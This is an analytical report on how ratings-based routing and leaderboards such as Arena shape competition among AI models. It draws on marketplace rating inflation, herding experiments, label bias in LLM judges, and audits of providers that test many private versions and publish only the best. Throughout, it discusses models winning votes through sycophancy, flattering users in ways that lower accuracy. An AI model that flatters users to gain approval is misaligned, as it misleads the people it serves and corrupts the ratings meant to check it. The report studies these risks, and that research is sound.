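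Raman and colleagues looked at Arena's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. After they removed differences in overall strength, two providers' profiles were typically about as similar as chance would produce. Some strengths lasted, such as Google's and Meta's tendency to do better in creative writing than in coding and mathematics.

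Providers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. The catch-up coefficient was 0.48, so a provider 10 points further behind the best rival in a category gained 4.8 points more there with its next leading model. Luck could explain part of this pattern, since an unluckily low score tends to rise next time. Raman and colleagues corrected for this using the ratings' margins of error, and the estimate barely changed.

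The gap between the leader and the rest of the field has also narrowed. Between July 2024 and September 2026, it shrank by 53% for the 10th-ranked model, 61% for the 20th, and 66% for the 50th.

Traffic on OpenRouter has not concentrated on a single model. Raman and colleagues measured its spread by the effective number of models, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared traffic shares. This number is ten when ten models have equal shares, and close to one when one of them gets nearly all the traffic. From January 2025 to August 2026, the effective number of models grew 2.4-fold and that of providers grew 2.7-fold. This is some evidence that close competition does not end in one model taking all the traffic. But OpenRouter's customers also choose by price and speed, so it is weak evidence about what would happen under a router that uses only satisfaction ratings.

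Raman and colleagues point out that these findings don't show that leaderboards caused the changes. Published research and similar hardware could also have brought the models closer together. The eight categories also don't separate accuracy from charm. A provider that gained 20 points in creative writing may have written better stories or praised users' drafts more warmly, and two providers with different strengths may flatter users equally. Small gains in approval do matter more now that the models are closer together, because the same gain moves a model past more rivals than it did in 2024.

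### When competition protects users

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition can give a user the benefits of a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals exactly match the user's, even if no provider voluntarily offers one.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Every sponsor prefers good treatment to bad but also wants to sell its own drug. Since a prescription for one company's drug is a lost sale for another, these biases cancel out when one averages over the sponsors. The general condition is that the user's interest u is close to a weighted sum of the providers' interests U_i,

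u ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c,

where no weight is negative, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error in the approximation.

In the version most like a router, providers first fix how their models will behave. The user then evaluates each model and uses only the one with the highest expected benefit. Collina and colleagues prove that in every stable outcome the user does as well as with a perfectly aligned model, to within 2ε.

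If the user did worse than this in a stable outcome, any provider could win the user by offering the perfectly aligned model. Because the outcome is stable, no provider wants to, so each must like the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one. But the user's interest is approximately a weighted sum of the providers' interests, so the user must also like the current outcome about as much as the aligned one, which contradicts the assumption that the user did worse.

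Sycophancy could undermine this argument, because averaging cancels biases only if they point in different directions. If every provider gains when users feel pleased, perhaps because pleased users come back more often, then each provider's interest is the user's interest plus the same extra term, and averaging does not remove that term.

The proof also depends on the user choosing by real benefit. If a router chooses by approval instead, it may not pick a provider that offers the perfectly aligned model. The guarantee could therefore fail even for drug companies whose biases cancel perfectly.

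Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of imperfect models can come close to a person's views. They gave an AI model 100 variants of a prompt and asked it to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then did the same for film ratings. The best weighted mixture had about 52% less error than the best single variant on ethics, and more than 70% less on films. A simple average did worse than the best single variant on films, so the errors don't cancel unless the weights are right. The theory requires that such weights exist, but nobody has to know them. The tests suggest that they often do exist for moral judgements and taste in films. Collina and colleagues did not test the effect of a shared incentive to please.

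*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that, with many users, the guarantee extends to all of them if providers can tailor their models to each one and a similar condition links each user's interest to the providers'. If every provider must offer everyone the same model, competition can produce models that tell users almost nothing useful, because a provider may withhold information from everyone to avoid outcomes it dislikes for a few.

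This suggests that personalisation benefits users, whereas the theories of newspaper slant suggested that a chatbot that knows a user's opinion can cater to it. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how users choose. Providers compete to give each user whatever wins that user over, which is real benefit in Collina and colleagues' theory and partly confirmation of the user's opinions in the newspaper theories.

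### Better models can leave users worse off

Competition can also fail users who judge answers perfectly. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) models users who each have a question with one right answer. Each user chooses at random among the providers that answer it correctly.

In the simplest example, 60% of users need the answer "1" and 40% need "0", and three providers cannot tell which users need which. A single provider would answer "1" to everyone and be wrong 40% of the time. With three providers, two answer "1" and the third answers "0", because that wins it 40% of the market instead of the third it would get if all three answered "1". Every user can then find a provider that gives the right answer.

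Now the technology improves, and providers can distinguish two equally large groups of users. In one group the answers still split 60 to 40, and in the other they split 80 to 20. This lowers the error of the best single model from 0.4 to 0.3. But in the second group, all three providers give the majority's answer, because a provider that switched to the minority's answer would get only 20% of those users, less than the third it gets now. That minority is 10% of all users, and no provider gives them the right answer, so users' loss rises from 0 to 0.1.

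The harm comes from lost variety, which is valuable here only because users recognise the right answer. If users instead picked among the same three providers at random, better models would help them, cutting their error rate from about 47% to 33%. Jagadeesan and colleagues' warning therefore applies mainly to questions whose answers users can easily check. On questions they can't check, a wide choice of models may just give them more chances to pick a pleasing wrong answer.

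An intermediary can cause a similar loss. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that each adopt one AI model and compete for users, who go to the platform they like best. In one example, two platforms serve two equally large groups. One platform adopts a model that scores 0.90 with the first group and 0.35 with the second, and the other adopts a model that scores 0.85 and 0.80. Users' average welfare is 0.85. When a third model appears that scores 0.91 and 0.77, both platforms switch to it, and average welfare falls to 0.84 because the second group loses the model that served it best. A router that can send each group to a different model would avoid this loss.

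### Where sycophancy could enter

None of these theories contains sycophancy explicitly. All of them leave room for it as an interpretation, but in different places.

| Theory | What decides who wins | Where flattery could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue and Raghavan | Value of the answer, with random mistakes | A mistake that always favours the same model |
| Chen and colleagues | Test score | Effort that raises the score but not the quality |
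| Raman and colleagues | Relative capability in each category | A capability that wins votes |
| Collina and colleagues | The user's real expected benefit | A bias that all providers share |
| Jagadeesan and colleagues | Whether the answer is right | Only by changing how users choose |
| Wei and colleagues | How much users like the output | The users' own preferences |

The theory of Chen and colleagues fits routing by satisfaction ratings best, since it separates a model's score from its quality, but it understates the harm. In that theory, the extra effort costs the provider money and leaves the model as good as before, whereas training a model to agree with its users can make its answers less accurate. The theory of Wei and colleagues measures welfare by how much users like what they get, so an answer that flattered them into a bad decision would count as an improvement.

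## Marketplace records: how ratings inflate

Online marketplaces collected ratings long before AI chatbots existed, and their sellers also gain or lose customers because of those ratings. On several marketplaces, scores have risen for years by more than buyers' satisfaction seems to justify. Such a rise without a matching rise in quality is called rating inflation. It matters for a router because it pushes scores together near the top of the scale, where small differences decide which model gets the traffic.

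### Rising scores on a labour market

The most detailed evidence comes from *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020), which studies a site where employers hire freelancers for remote jobs such as programming and data entry. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) identifies the site as Upwork. Employers rate each finished job from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Scores also rose on four other marketplaces, including one for holiday homes and one for local services.

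Better work could explain such a rise. A change in who uses the site could also explain it, but scores rose just as much for first-time employers, first-time freelancers, cheap jobs and expensive ones. To separate inflation from real improvement, Filippas and colleagues needed a second measure of satisfaction that was less likely to inflate.

For a time, the site collected one such measure by privately asking employers whether they would hire the same freelancer again. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave more than four stars. Employers who were privately happy almost never gave a bad public score. The site later replaced the question with a private scale from 0 to 10, and over the following months private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose.

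The private scores cover too short a period to explain the long rise, so the researchers turned to written reviews. They trained a statistical model on 1,492 early reviews to predict the star score from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The average score in this comparison started at 3.96 stars. If the same words had kept earning the same number of stars, it would have reached 4.25 by early 2016, but it actually reached 4.86. The share of the rise due to inflation is therefore

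(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) ≈ 68%.

Single phrases changed in value too. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

The 68% estimate depends on the method. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards. Both estimates are too low if reviewers' language also became more generous. Inflation was clearly large, but some of the rise probably reflected real improvement.

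### Why raters became lenient

Filippas and colleagues explain the leniency by what a bad score costs the person who gives it. An employer who received bad work gets some benefit, b, from saying so. But a bad score lowers the freelancer's future pay by an amount Δw, and the employer bears a fraction c of that loss, as guilt, complaints or poorer cooperation. The employer hides the bad experience if

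b ≤ c × Δw.

This explains why scores are high but not why they keep rising. The researchers argue that scores keep rising only if the same score does more harm to a freelancer over time. When most freelancers have five stars, four stars marks someone as below average. Employers then become reluctant to give four stars, which makes that score rarer and even more harmful.

Their formal model has only two scores, good and bad. In this model, the penalty for a bad score shrinks as more employers hide bad work, because a good score is then weaker evidence of quality. Suppose half of freelancers succeed 90% of the time and the rest 50%. Under their formula, a bad score costs a freelancer 19% of the value of a successful job if all employers are honest, and 13% if almost none are. Inflation therefore slows and then stops, much as the site's scores rose fastest in 2007 and later flattened. A standard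 can keep shifting upwards only on a scale with several steps, such as stars, so this shouldn't affect a single thumbs up or down in the same way.

A policy change let the researchers test whether potential harm to freelancers affects ratings. In March 2015, the site began publishing averages of the private scores, updated only after five new ratings so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which score. Private scores began to rise at once, but the tone of written reviews barely changed. The gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the text widened by about 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. Fear of retaliation is a poor explanation for this small effect, since the ratings stayed anonymous. Employers seem to have wanted to avoid harming freelancers. Filippas and colleagues acknowledge that freelancers may instead have begun asking for high private scores or offering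 to make up for poor work.

### Retaliation and silence on Airbnb

Airbnb's scores are bunched even more tightly. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers, in *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*, found that 94% of listings with at least three reviews averaged 4.5 stars or more in 2015, and 91% did in 2018. Only 26% of hotels on TripAdvisor scored that high in 2015. Much of this gap reflects the type of property, because 84% of TripAdvisor's holiday rentals also reached 4.5 stars. For roughly 2,000 properties listed on both sites, the average ratings differed by only 0.1 stars.

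The two sites disagreed much more about which properties were better. The agreement between their 2015 rankings ranged from 0.05 in San Diego to 0.33 in Los Angeles, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The two groups of guests may have different tastes, but when scores are this close, a property's rank depends heavily on who happens to rate it.

Safari, in *Review Text as a Leading Indicator of Displayed Reputation*, compared 216,248 listings across 34 US markets in 2025 and 2026 and found that ratings were still bunched, with a typical listing showing between 4.5 and 5 stars. The review text contains some information that the stars have lost, since listings whose earlier reviews were warmer in tone tended to gain stars over the following year. The gain was only about a hundredth of a star for a typical difference in warmth.

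Hosts and guests on Airbnb rate each other, so a guest might inflate a rating for fear of getting a bad one back. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) tested this in a large experiment, reported in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*. Airbnb hid some users' reviews until both sides had submitted theirs or the review period ended, and published other users' reviews immediately. According to Holtz and Fradkin, hiding reviews raised the rate of reviews with negative text by 12% among guests and 17% among hosts. Guests also gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, since they could no longer use them to punish a critical host. But the average rating from guests fell by only 0.25%, so fear of retaliation explains very little of Airbnb's high scores.

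Missing reviews explain more of the inflation, because guests who don't write one are apparently less satisfied than those who do. In a second experiment, Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to half of a group of guests who had gone many days without reviewing their stay. The offer brought in more reviews, and the share with five stars was eight percentage points lower.

Neither change improved the market much. Hiding reviews didn't reduce adverse selection, in which poor sellers thrive because buyers can't tell them from good ones. *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021) found that the coupons had negligible effects on demand and on how well guests and listings were matched. Fradkin's essay *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* reports that the extra reviews were more negative but less closely related to quality.

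### Which causes apply to a machine

Of these causes, only retaliation clearly doesn't apply when people rate an AI model, since the model can't rate them back. Applying the others to AI is an inference.

Users should feel less sympathy for a chatbot than for a freelancer, who can lose work over a bad rating. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation when people rate products, and note that product scores tend to be lower and more spread out, and sometimes fall over time. But a chatbot talks like a person, and some users may hesitate to mark down one that has just been warm and apologetic. If they do, a friendly manner earns a model leniency for bad answers as well as approval for good ones.

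AI ratings can easily miss dissatisfied users too, since someone who dislikes an answer can just close the window. These missing ratings distort a comparison between models only if they affect the models differently. That could happen if a pleasant tone discourages complaints, or if one model's failures are harder to notice.

Chatbot users' rating standards may rise over time instead of falling. The fall in marketplace standards depends on raters knowing how a score affects the seller, and chatbot users rarely know how their ratings affect a model. But they do get used to better answers, so an answer that impressed them two years ago may now disappoint. A router that pools old and new ratings would then favour older models, whose ratings came from users who expected less.

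Habit could also inflate ratings. Garg and Johari tested new rating questions on a labour market in *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) and saw no overall inflation during the test, but clients who rated often did become more lenient, perhaps by a full point after 100 ratings. Someone who uses a chatbot all day could give that many within weeks. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?* found instead that raters inflate most in the middle of their time on a platform and later become more candid out of commitment to its community, but a person rating a private chat has no such community.

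Marketplaces may also want high scores. Decker's *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?* (2022) models how Airbnb profits from giving all adequate listings the same five stars, since this makes guests willing to consider more of them. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) shows that a platform's own incentives can be enough to inflate ratings. A router's operator has less reason to make its ratings less distinct, because the router uses them to choose between models.

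### Pairwise votes: more flattery, same scores

Pairwise votes can't inflate overall. Every vote for one model is a vote against another, so the average win rate stays at 50% however generous voters become. Bradley-Terry scores can't show a general rise either, because only the differences between scores have meaning.

A rise in flattery across all models therefore doesn't show up in their win rates. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and flattery wins 55% of votes against a plain answer. If one provider adds flattery, its win rate rises from 50% to 55%. If the other follows, both return to 50%, but users now get flattery from both. Either provider would drop to 45% if it alone stopped. Length and polish can spread in the same way if voters favour them.

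Comparing new models with old ones would reveal a change but not its cause, because both flattering models and better ones would win more votes than older models. The method that Filippas and colleagues used on written reviews suggests a test. Researchers could use early models to estimate how votes depend on an answer's accuracy, then check whether later models win more votes than their accuracy predicts. Any excess would show that something other than accuracy was winning votes, but this might be clearer writing as well as flattery.

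### Thumbs and stars: small gaps near the top

Thumbs and stars can rise for every model at once. Suppose satisfied users always give a thumbs up, and some dissatisfied users do so as well, out of politeness. The share of thumbs up is then

1 − h(1 − s),

where s is the share of users who are satisfied and h is the share of dissatisfied users who give a thumbs down. The table shows three invented models.

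| Model | Satisfied users | Thumbs up if h is 10% for all | Thumbs up if h is 4% for C only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| B | 78% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| C | 70% | 97.0% | 98.8% |

Politeness shrinks the gap between A and B from 8 points to 0.8. A router would need about 2,200 ratings of each model to tell them apart with reasonable confidence, compared with about 180 if everyone were honest. These scores are no higher than those on real marketplaces. *Two is better than one* (Shan, Sun and Wang, 2026) cites an average of 99.3% positive ratings for eBay sellers.

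The last column is more worrying. Model C satisfies the fewest users, but its charm makes dissatisfied users less willing to complain. This changes the ratings of fewer than 2 users in 100, but that is enough to rank C first and could send it all the traffic.

Pairwise voting gives better protection against a model whose charm discourages complaints. If users prefer a satisfying answer to an unsatisfying one and otherwise choose at random, A wins 58% of its votes against C, so C's charm would have to change the votes of 8 users in 100 for C to tie. But pairwise voting can't reveal a rise in flattery that all models share.

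Strong rewards can make the bunching worse. In *Suspicious Perfection* (Nguyen, 2026), sellers can pay to raise their displayed score. As the bonus for a top rating grows, almost all of them display one, and the rating becomes uninformative. Traffic from a router could act as such a bonus if providers can raise their ratings by training models to please users. A router that compares thumbs-up rates to a decimal place could still pick a top model, but its lead over the others might mean very little.

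Better rating forms could restore some of the lost information. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) found that when a platform replaced its two-level driver ratings with stars, the ratings better predicted the tone of drivers' next reviews. Shan and colleagues would keep yes-or-no ratings but ask different users different questions, some lenient and some as demanding as "was your experience the best you have ever had?" In their theory, the ideal questions have sharp, evenly spaced thresholds. With k ratings per item, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly is then 1 − 1/(k + 1), or 90% with nine ratings. Real users would answer less consistently. The questions would also still measure satisfaction, so where users can't spot errors, a router might only get better at finding the model that pleases them most.

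## Randomised experiments: how early ratings steer later ones

Marketplace records can't easily show whether one high rating causes the next, because a good product would earn both anyway. Some researchers have therefore added early ratings at random to test for herding, in which raters or buyers follow earlier ratings instead of their own judgement.

### A random first vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran a five-month experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. They randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with an up-vote, a down-vote or neither. MIT News reports that the next viewer was 32% more likely to up-vote a comment that had started with an up-vote, and that such comments ended with scores 25% higher on average.

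A random down-vote had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some users followed the down-vote while others corrected it by voting the comment up, and the two reactions cancelled out. The sociologist Duncan Watts suggested to MIT News that this asymmetry would make sense if the site's users tended to be positive, and asked whether other sites would show it too.

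Taylor and his co-authors found that the up-vote made the same kinds of users vote up more often, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. They found little sign that it attracted a more generous set of voters. The effect also varied by topic. Users herded on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT, general news or "fun". These topics don't divide neatly by whether quality is a matter of opinion, since economics and "fun" don't fit that pattern.

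A larger trial on Reddit gave different results. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) cast random votes on 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments and recorded the scores four days later, excluding their own votes.

| Random vote | Change in average final score, posts | Change in average final score, comments |
|---|---|---|
| Up | +11.0% | No significant change |
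| Down | −5.2% | −37.4% |

Users didn't correct the down-votes this time, probably because Reddit ranks posts and comments by their votes, whereas the comments in the earlier experiment appeared in chronological order. By default, Reddit shows only the top 200 comments under a post, so a single down-vote can hide a comment from the users who might have corrected the vote. Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the gain from up-votes to visibility as well. A router is similar to Reddit in that its ratings also determine what people see.

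### The same songs in eight separate worlds

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, asked how much of a hit song's success is luck. On a website, 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs, and its downloads served as the measure of a song's quality. The other visitors were split into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, and they also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

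Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. Which songs became popular also varied from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. In a second version of the experiment, the website listed songs in order of downloads instead of at random, and success became more unequal and less predictable.

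The average visitor listened to fewer than four songs. Download counts therefore influenced which songs people tried, and people could not find out that a song was good without trying it.

If the results carry over to routers, luck is unlikely to keep a bad model at the top, but it could easily decide which of several good models ranks first. The leading models on Arena have such similar scores that they are more like the songs in the middle than the best or worst songs.

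### When crowds correct themselves

*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) argues that false leads usually fade. A lead lasts only if later people, influenced by it, choose the leading option at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 15% of people would choose A over B on their own, but 95% of the first group happen to choose A. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to the crowd, 55% choose A. With groups of equal size, A's overall share is now 75%, so 45% of the third group choose A, and the lead continues to shrink.

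Van de Rijt reanalysed the music data to measure how closely the order of songs by downloads in each world matched their order by quality, with 1 again meaning the same order. Between the first and second half of the downloads, average agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.78 when songs were listed randomly, and from 0.57 to 0.66 when they were listed by popularity. Downloads therefore came to match quality more closely in both cases, but the improvement was smaller when popular songs were listed first.

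He then ran a new experiment with 5,068 people and seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers or two pieces of music. He gave the less popular option in each pair a false lead, with about 93% of the displayed votes. When participants could see and choose both options, the better one recovered its majority in all seven cases.

In another version, participants saw only the options that two randomly drawn predecessors had chosen. If both predecessors had chosen the same option, the participant had no choice to make. This time the worse option locked in for two of the seven questions, though only about 550 people took part, so the exact count means little. Losing access to the alternative can sustain a bad choice, which seeing what others like seldom does for long. This matters for routers because one that returns a single answer restricts access even more than this experiment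 did.

### Early reviewers are different people

Early ratings can mislead even if nobody copies earlier ratings. *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews* (Li and Hitt, 2007) is an observational study rather than a randomised experiment, and covers 2,203 hardback books on Amazon. Ratings fell over time for 71% of the books and rose for 18%. On average, a book's rating started about 0.42 stars above its long-run level and lost half of that excess in about four and a half weeks.

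They attribute the fall in ratings to an author's fans buying and reviewing first. Ratings were indeed more likely to fall when the author had published many books. Later buyers didn't allow for this. An early rating that was 0.23 stars too high raised sales by about 12%, as much as a price cut of $4.71 on a $17.24 book. For roughly a fifth of the books, the rating dropped below its long-run level for a while, apparently because the inflated score had attracted people who then disliked the book. Li and Hitt estimate that about 135 people per title bought such a book by mistake in the first six weeks.

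The first people to try a new AI model are probably enthusiasts too, if they have to select it themselves. Their tastes could bias its score in either direction. Programmers who test every new release may catch errors that later users would miss, which would make early ratings reward accuracy more than later ones. Fans of a company may forgive its model's errors. Anonymous comparisons reduce this bias because voters don't pick the models, but the voters may still differ from the people the router later serves.

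### The loop inside a router

A router that learns only from ratings of the answers it delivers also collects new ratings mostly for the model with the best score, because it sends requests to that model. A model with a low score gets few requests and so few chances to raise its score, and a new model may have no score at all.

Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated a market in which ten users put factual questions to competing models. The users came to favour models that answered correctly, though they occasionally chose one at random. Six models competed for the first half of each run, and a seventh joined for the second half. Qwen3, the most accurate of the seven, received 57.8% of the second-half traffic when it had been present from the start and 36.0% when it arrived late. Most of the traffic it lost by arriving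 late went to Kimi K2.5, the second most accurate. An early start made little difference to DeepSeek V3.2, a middling model, which got about 12% either way. With so few users, some of these results may be due to chance.

Suppose models A and B each satisfy 80% of users, and every user gives an honest thumbs up or down. The router tries each model on ten requests. A gets eight thumbs up, as expected, but B has bad luck and gets six. A model that satisfies 80% of users will get six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight.

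If the router now sends every request to the model with the higher average, B gets another request only if A's average falls below 60%, which has about a 1% chance of ever happening. Otherwise, B's score stays at 60% however many people use the service.

Now suppose the router sends 10% of requests to a model picked at random. Half of these go to B, so B gets about 50 new ratings per 1,000 requests. The table counts only B's first ten ratings and those it gets from these random requests.

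| Requests after the trial | B's average, no exploration | B's expected average, with exploration | Chance that B is ahead, with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 76.7% | about 25% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 79.6% | about 41% |

Once B takes the lead, it gets most of the traffic and its average settles near 80% much faster. Exploration doesn't lower satisfaction here, since the models are equally good. If B really satisfied only 60% of users, sending it 5% of requests would lower overall satisfaction by one percentage point. A router could reduce that loss by exploring mainly the models with few ratings.

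Without exploration, a router corrects scores that are too high more reliably than scores that are too low. A model whose early score is too high keeps getting traffic, so new ratings bring the score down. If the early score is too low, the model gets no traffic and therefore no new ratings that could raise it.

Comparisons between models that the router did not choose also break the loop in which early ratings steer later ones. Arena's pairwise votes provide such comparisons for Max, as long as enough of the votes include new models.

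### What blind votes do and don't block

Arena's voters see neither the models' names nor their scores before they vote, so neither can influence their votes. Outside the blind vote, though, a router's public ranking shows people which model others prefer, its default setting determines which model most of them try, and a label on the answer may affect how they rate it.

Experiments confirm that labels influence human raters, though they mostly test whether people prefer human work. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), raters' preference for AI-rephrased text rose from 51.2% without labels to 68.4% when it was falsely labelled as human. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), participants judged which of two literary passages better matched a given style. They chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time without labels and 61.5% when the labels credited it to a human.

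Expectations about a system can also raise ratings without improving results. In an experiment in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solving word puzzles rated performance higher when they believed an AI was adapting the difficulty to them, although their error rates did not change significantly. None of these three studies compared the names of rival AI companies, so applying their findings to labels such as Claude and Gemini is an inference, and it assumes that users have clear expectations of each brand.

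The brand experiments used AI judges, models that grade other models' answers. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that when Gemini was the judge, its preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51% under false labels, and in one comparison Claude's text fell from 60% under its true label to 18% when labelled as Gemini's. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) argues that tests with real model names can't separate a judge's preference for itself from the effect of the brand's reputation.

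A more recent test with medical answers found that showing names had almost no effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 2.98 places too high when names were hidden and 2.90 places too high when they were shown. The bias probably came from recognisable features such as style and formatting. Hiding names would not remove that kind of bias, and human voters who know a model's style may have it too.

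### How a flattering first impression can last

Herding amplifies any early lead in ratings equally, whether it came from accuracy or flattery. But flattery may have an advantage at the start, because users respond to praise immediately, while errors can take weeks to surface.

Suppose a flattering model and an accurate one have 100 ratings each. At first, 85% of users approve of the flattering model and 75% of the accurate one. After some weeks, users have learned from their mistakes, and their approval would now be 78% for the flattering model and 82% for the accurate one. A router without exploration sends every request to the model with the higher average, so the accurate model gets no new ratings and its score stays at 75%. The flattering model's average falls towards 78%, which is still higher, so the router keeps choosing it even after users have come to prefer the accurate model.

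If 10% of requests go to a random model, the accurate model takes the lead after about 1,900 requests. This works only because the users in the example learn. If users still can't detect errors when they rate, random routing only gives a more precise measure of how much they like flattery. A visible ranking could slow the correction further by raising the leader's ratings, as the random up-votes did for comments.

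Use on OpenRouter is increasingly spread across models, which is evidence against strong lock-in so far. Developers there can see the alternatives and switch to them, as people could in van de Rijt's crowds when they corrected themselves. New models also arrive so often that few leads last long. When a router chooses for its users, they no longer compare models and switch between them, and new models can keep leads short only if the router sends them enough traffic to receive a score.

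## Audits of manipulation: bought reviews, selected entries and rigged votes

Luck and herding distort ratings without anyone intending it. Sellers also game ratings, deliberately raising them in ways that don't improve the product for users. Researchers have caught hotels, restaurants and Amazon sellers doing this, and have more recently looked for similar practices among AI providers.

### How researchers catch fake reviews

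A good fake review looks like a real one, so researchers usually have to detect it indirectly. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia and TripAdvisor. Faking was much easier on TripAdvisor because anyone could post a review there, while Expedia accepted reviews only from customers. They then compared hotels with strong and weak reasons to cheat. They argue that independent hotels whose owners have no other hotels gain most from fake reviews, and that branded chain hotels whose owners have many hotels gain least.

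Suppose an independent hotel gets five stars in 50% of its TripAdvisor reviews and 40% of its Expedia reviews, while a chain hotel gets 45% and 41%. Comparing each hotel with itself removes the effect of its real quality and leaves gaps of 10 and 4 points. Subtracting one gap from the other removes any general difference between the two sites. The remaining 6 points are a sign of fake praise. (These numbers are invented.)

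Compared with other hotels, those with a strong reason to cheat had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia. Their neighbours also had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor. The neighbours' reviews are the more convincing evidence of cheating. Fans of independent hotels might prefer to post on TripAdvisor, which could explain the extra five-star reviews but not the neighbours' worse ones.

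Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied the restaurant reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the total. Any such filter misses some fakes and catches some honest reviews, so they also studied businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting operation. According to Alabama Public Radio (2013), which covered an early version of the study, restaurants with few or poor reviews were more likely to post fake reviews praising themselves. Chain restaurants, which benefit less from Yelp, cheated less. Restaurants with more competition nearby were more likely to be involved in fraud, including fake attacks on rivals.

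Restaurants with few reviews cheat more, partly because each fake review changes their average more. If a restaurant has 10 reviews averaging 3.5 stars, one fake five-star review raises its average by 0.14 stars. If it has 200 reviews with the same average, the fake adds less than 0.01.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Ratings rose briefly while the sellers were buying reviews. After they stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that the fake reviews mostly promoted poor products and that disappointed customers later corrected the ratings.

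Competition gives sellers a reason to cheat and to attack rivals, but the hotel and restaurant studies suggest that a seller's own position also strongly affects whether it cheats. The same may hold for AI, in which case a new company with one model and few votes would probably be the most tempted to buy votes. A satisfaction router would increase the temptation for every company, because a higher rating would bring customers directly. However, the main audit of an AI leaderboard found large companies using a subtler method that involved no fake votes.

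### Choosing the best of many entries

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million votes on Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some providers privately tested many versions of a model under code names and published a score only for the one they released. Academic laboratories tested no private versions, while Meta tested 27 on the main leaderboard in one month before it launched Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

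A provider that tests many versions and keeps the best will usually get a score that is partly luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

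Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, so nothing was wrong with them. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a provider that sees both scores before choosing can keep the one that was higher by luck.

The two sides also disagreed about how much a provider gains. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. Arena put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. That figure is plausible if the gain comes only from luck. After 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a score by about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical copies would on average score about 14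 points too high.

But the versions a provider tests differ in how much voters like them. Suppose a provider tests 27 versions, whose real appeal typically differs from the average by 8 points, and chance typically moves each score by 6 points. The winner will score about 20 points above the average version. Roughly 7 of those points are luck and will disappear with new votes, but the other 13 will stay because voters prefer that version. On Arena's table of late November 2026, 13 points would have lifted the tenth model to third.

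Arena attributed any lasting gain to "substantial model improvements" and said that helping providers find their best models is a good thing. This is true if voters prefer a version because it is more accurate or clearer, but if they prefer it because it flatters them, new votes will only confirm the choice.

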